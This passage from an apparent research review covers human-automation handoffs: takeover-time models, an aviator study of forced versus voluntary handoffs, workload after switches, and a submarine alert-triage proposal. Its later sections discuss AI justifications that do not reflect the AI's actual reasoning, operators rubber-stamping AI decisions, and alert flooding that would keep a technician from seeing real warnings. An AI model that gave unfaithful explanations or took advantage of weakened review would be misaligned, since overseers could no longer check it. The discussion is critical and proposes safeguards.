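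More accurate predictions came from QN-ACTR, which combines ACT-R with a mathematical theory of queues. In *Modeling Driver Take-Over Reaction Time and Emergency Response Time*, Deng, Cao and colleagues connected it to a driving simulator and predicted reaction times with and without visual or listening tasks. The typical error was 0.5 seconds, or 9% on average, and R² was 0.96. Because they adjusted no parameters to fit the human data, this is some of the best evidence that an architecture can predict reaction times in a handoff.

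*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a statistical formula, based on 753 takeovers, that predicts takeover time from the time available, the traffic, the lane, the driver's age and how often the driver had taken over before. On data from five other studies, its typical error was 0.81 seconds and its adjusted R² was 0.43. This error isn't directly comparable with QN-ACTR's, because QN-ACTR was tested on a narrower set of conditions. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same new drivers.

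Average takeover times poorly predict how long any one handoff will take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers tended to take over more slowly when they were doing demanding activities and more quickly in urgent situations. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, conclude that existing methods still predict individual drivers' takeover times poorly, especially in accounting for differences in experience and mental ability.

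Some existing cars give so little warning that better prediction wouldn't help. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Even Scharfe and Russwinkel's overly fast simulated driver takes 0.62 seconds to move its hands to the wheel.

### Who should start a handoff

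An assistant can ask before it takes a task or simply take it, and it can explain its reasons or not. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations on 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flying hours. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each combination, watching lights, answering the radio, keeping a circle centred and managing fuel.

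The "transparent" display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for changing the automation. The "opaque" display had only the automation switches. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the system made the change and the aviator couldn't reverse it. The automation performed at about the level of a good beginner.

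The controller used IMPRINT, a US Army tool that estimates workload from how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. The researchers calculated scores in advance for all 192 combinations of tasks, and the controller looked up the score for the current situation and the next five seconds. They describe no cognitive architecture in the controller. The controller therefore had no model of what an individual aviator had noticed or forgotten, and the study can't show whether ACT-R or Soar would have timed the handoffs better.

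Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and harmed situation awareness, while voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Their averages support the second half of that advice much better than the first:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
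|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for watching lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With the transparent display, aviators multitasked better, watched the lights slightly better and were much better at anticipating what would happen next. They did better with the opaque display only on comprehension. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings and physiological measures did not differ significantly between the displays.

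The conclusion about workload rests on a combined score from principal components analysis. The direction of such a score is arbitrary, so the researchers may have interpreted it backwards. Whether or not they did, these results are a poor argument for hiding an assistant's reasoning. Still, *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that constantly monitoring extra information can raise workload, which is a reason to be selective about explanations. The paper describes a system that offered information only when it detected too much or too little trust, which improved trust and team performance.

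The benefit of voluntary handoffs is more convincing. Comprehension and radio performance improved with both displays, although some of the gain in comprehension may come from the questions. One was about which tasks had recently been automated, which an aviator who had pressed the switches would remember more easily.

The evidence on trust came mostly from eye movements. Aviators watched the automated fuel task less if they had chosen to hand it over, but their questionnaire ratings of trust barely changed. Watching less could also reflect complacency, so the result is clearer evidence that choice affected monitoring than that trust became better calibrated.

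### Workload after a handoff

Switching a task between manual and automatic control can add to an operator's workload, even when the switch leaves the operator with one less task. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments with 40 people each, using a multitasking simulation and IMPRINT models. Workload stayed raised for a while after a switch. Rowan argues that both workload models and system designs need to account for this effect.

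The workload left over from a handoff could mislead an assistant that uses workload to decide when to help. Suppose the assistant takes over a task whenever estimated workload exceeds 70. The operator's workload is 75, the task accounts for 15 of that, and the handoff temporarily adds 12. Workload just after the handoff is 72, so the assistant takes another task and disrupts the operator again. If it had waited until half the added workload had faded, workload would have been 66 and the operator could have kept the other task.

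A controller that re-estimates workload every few seconds, as SAHRTA does, is especially prone to this problem. It could wait a fixed time after each handoff, or the operator model could represent the extra work of catching up. ACT-R already has a possible mechanism, because a person who resumes a task may have to retrieve its problem state. Researchers would need to test whether that retrieval accounts for the extra workload, which may also come from checking whether the automation is working.

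### The load of supervising AI

Reviewing an AI system's work can overload an operator. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who manages the combat systems and also monitors the cybersecurity of nearly a thousand connected devices. AI systems investigate possible attacks and write step-by-step justifications faster than the technician can read them. These justifications don't always reflect how the AI reached its conclusion, so the technician can't check a conclusion just by reading its justification.

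Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams couldn't act on 67% of them and said that 83% were false alarms. In such conditions, people may stop looking at alerts or approve the AI's decisions without thinking, which leaves them nominally in charge but with little influence.

The proposed system would estimate the technician's load from records the submarine already keeps. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load. Based on this load and the risk of each alert, the system would handle the alert automatically, ask the technician to check one step, request a full review or send the alert to experts on shore. The technician would receive fewer low-value alerts during busy periods.

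This could free attention for the alerts that matter, but it also lets the AI decide more when people are least able to check it. As safeguards, Conklin and colleagues propose that the system record everything it handles alone and regularly require people to review some of those cases. They also treat the risk of attack separately from load, so a busy technician would still receive more alerts when outside connections made an attack more likely.

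An attacker might still exploit the load estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude the rate of display changes because an attacker could influence it, yet they include the number of alerts when estimating the technician's capacity. Flooding the screen with alerts could then make the technician seem too busy to see a real warning. The proposal has not been tested with users, and its central assumption, that such records predict how well people review alerts, remains a hypothesis. The proposal uses fixed rules and no cognitive architecture.

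### Objections to monitoring operators' minds

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a study in which people supervised a simulated system that looked for troops in satellite data. The system was right either 67% or 84% of the time, and the researchers used each person's physiological signals and behaviour to model how their trust changed.

Such data raise privacy concerns because a fitted operator model records how well someone remembers, how fast they react and how they cope with fatigue. An employer could use this record to decide promotions or blame someone for an accident. Operators who knew this might look at instruments just so that the eye tracker would record it, which would make the model less accurate.

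Conklin and colleagues' system estimates load for the whole control room and needs no electrodes or eye trackers, "nothing that requires consent, hygiene, or recalibration at a watch change". This is less intrusive and avoids comparing individuals. But consent is still an issue, because the system would use an estimate of people's mental capacity to decide what they see. The records that let inspectors check the AI could also show a supervisor how each technician performed under pressure. Limiting who can use the data, and for how long, would address this risk more directly than changing the sensor.

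Consent is also harder to give freely at work. The aviators in the Army study could decline to take part, but a pilot whose aircraft comes with such a system might have to accept it or lose the job. A system can be unfair even to people who agree to it. Conklin and colleagues warn that a load estimate must not consistently disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs from the average.

Someone could also use a model of an operator's trust to manipulate that trust. Lebiere and colleagues explored how attackers might make people rely too much or too little on automation, and note that researchers have already used personalised cognitive models to deceive cyber attackers. They suggest using the same models to detect such interference and restore appropriate trust. That defence depends on who controls the model, since a company could also use it to make customers trust a poor product.

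The objection to losing authority is strongest for forced handoffs, which can leave an operator responsible for a task without control over it. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend "autonomy-by-consent", in which the crew start or confirm each handoff. They also cite the counterargument that a forced takeover can save someone who is unconscious or too slow to respond. As a compromise, they suggest reserving forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, explaining why the takeover happened and giving the crew a quick way to take back control. Pilots could also agree before a flight on the conditions that would allow a takeover, so the system would not need consent from someone unable to respond.
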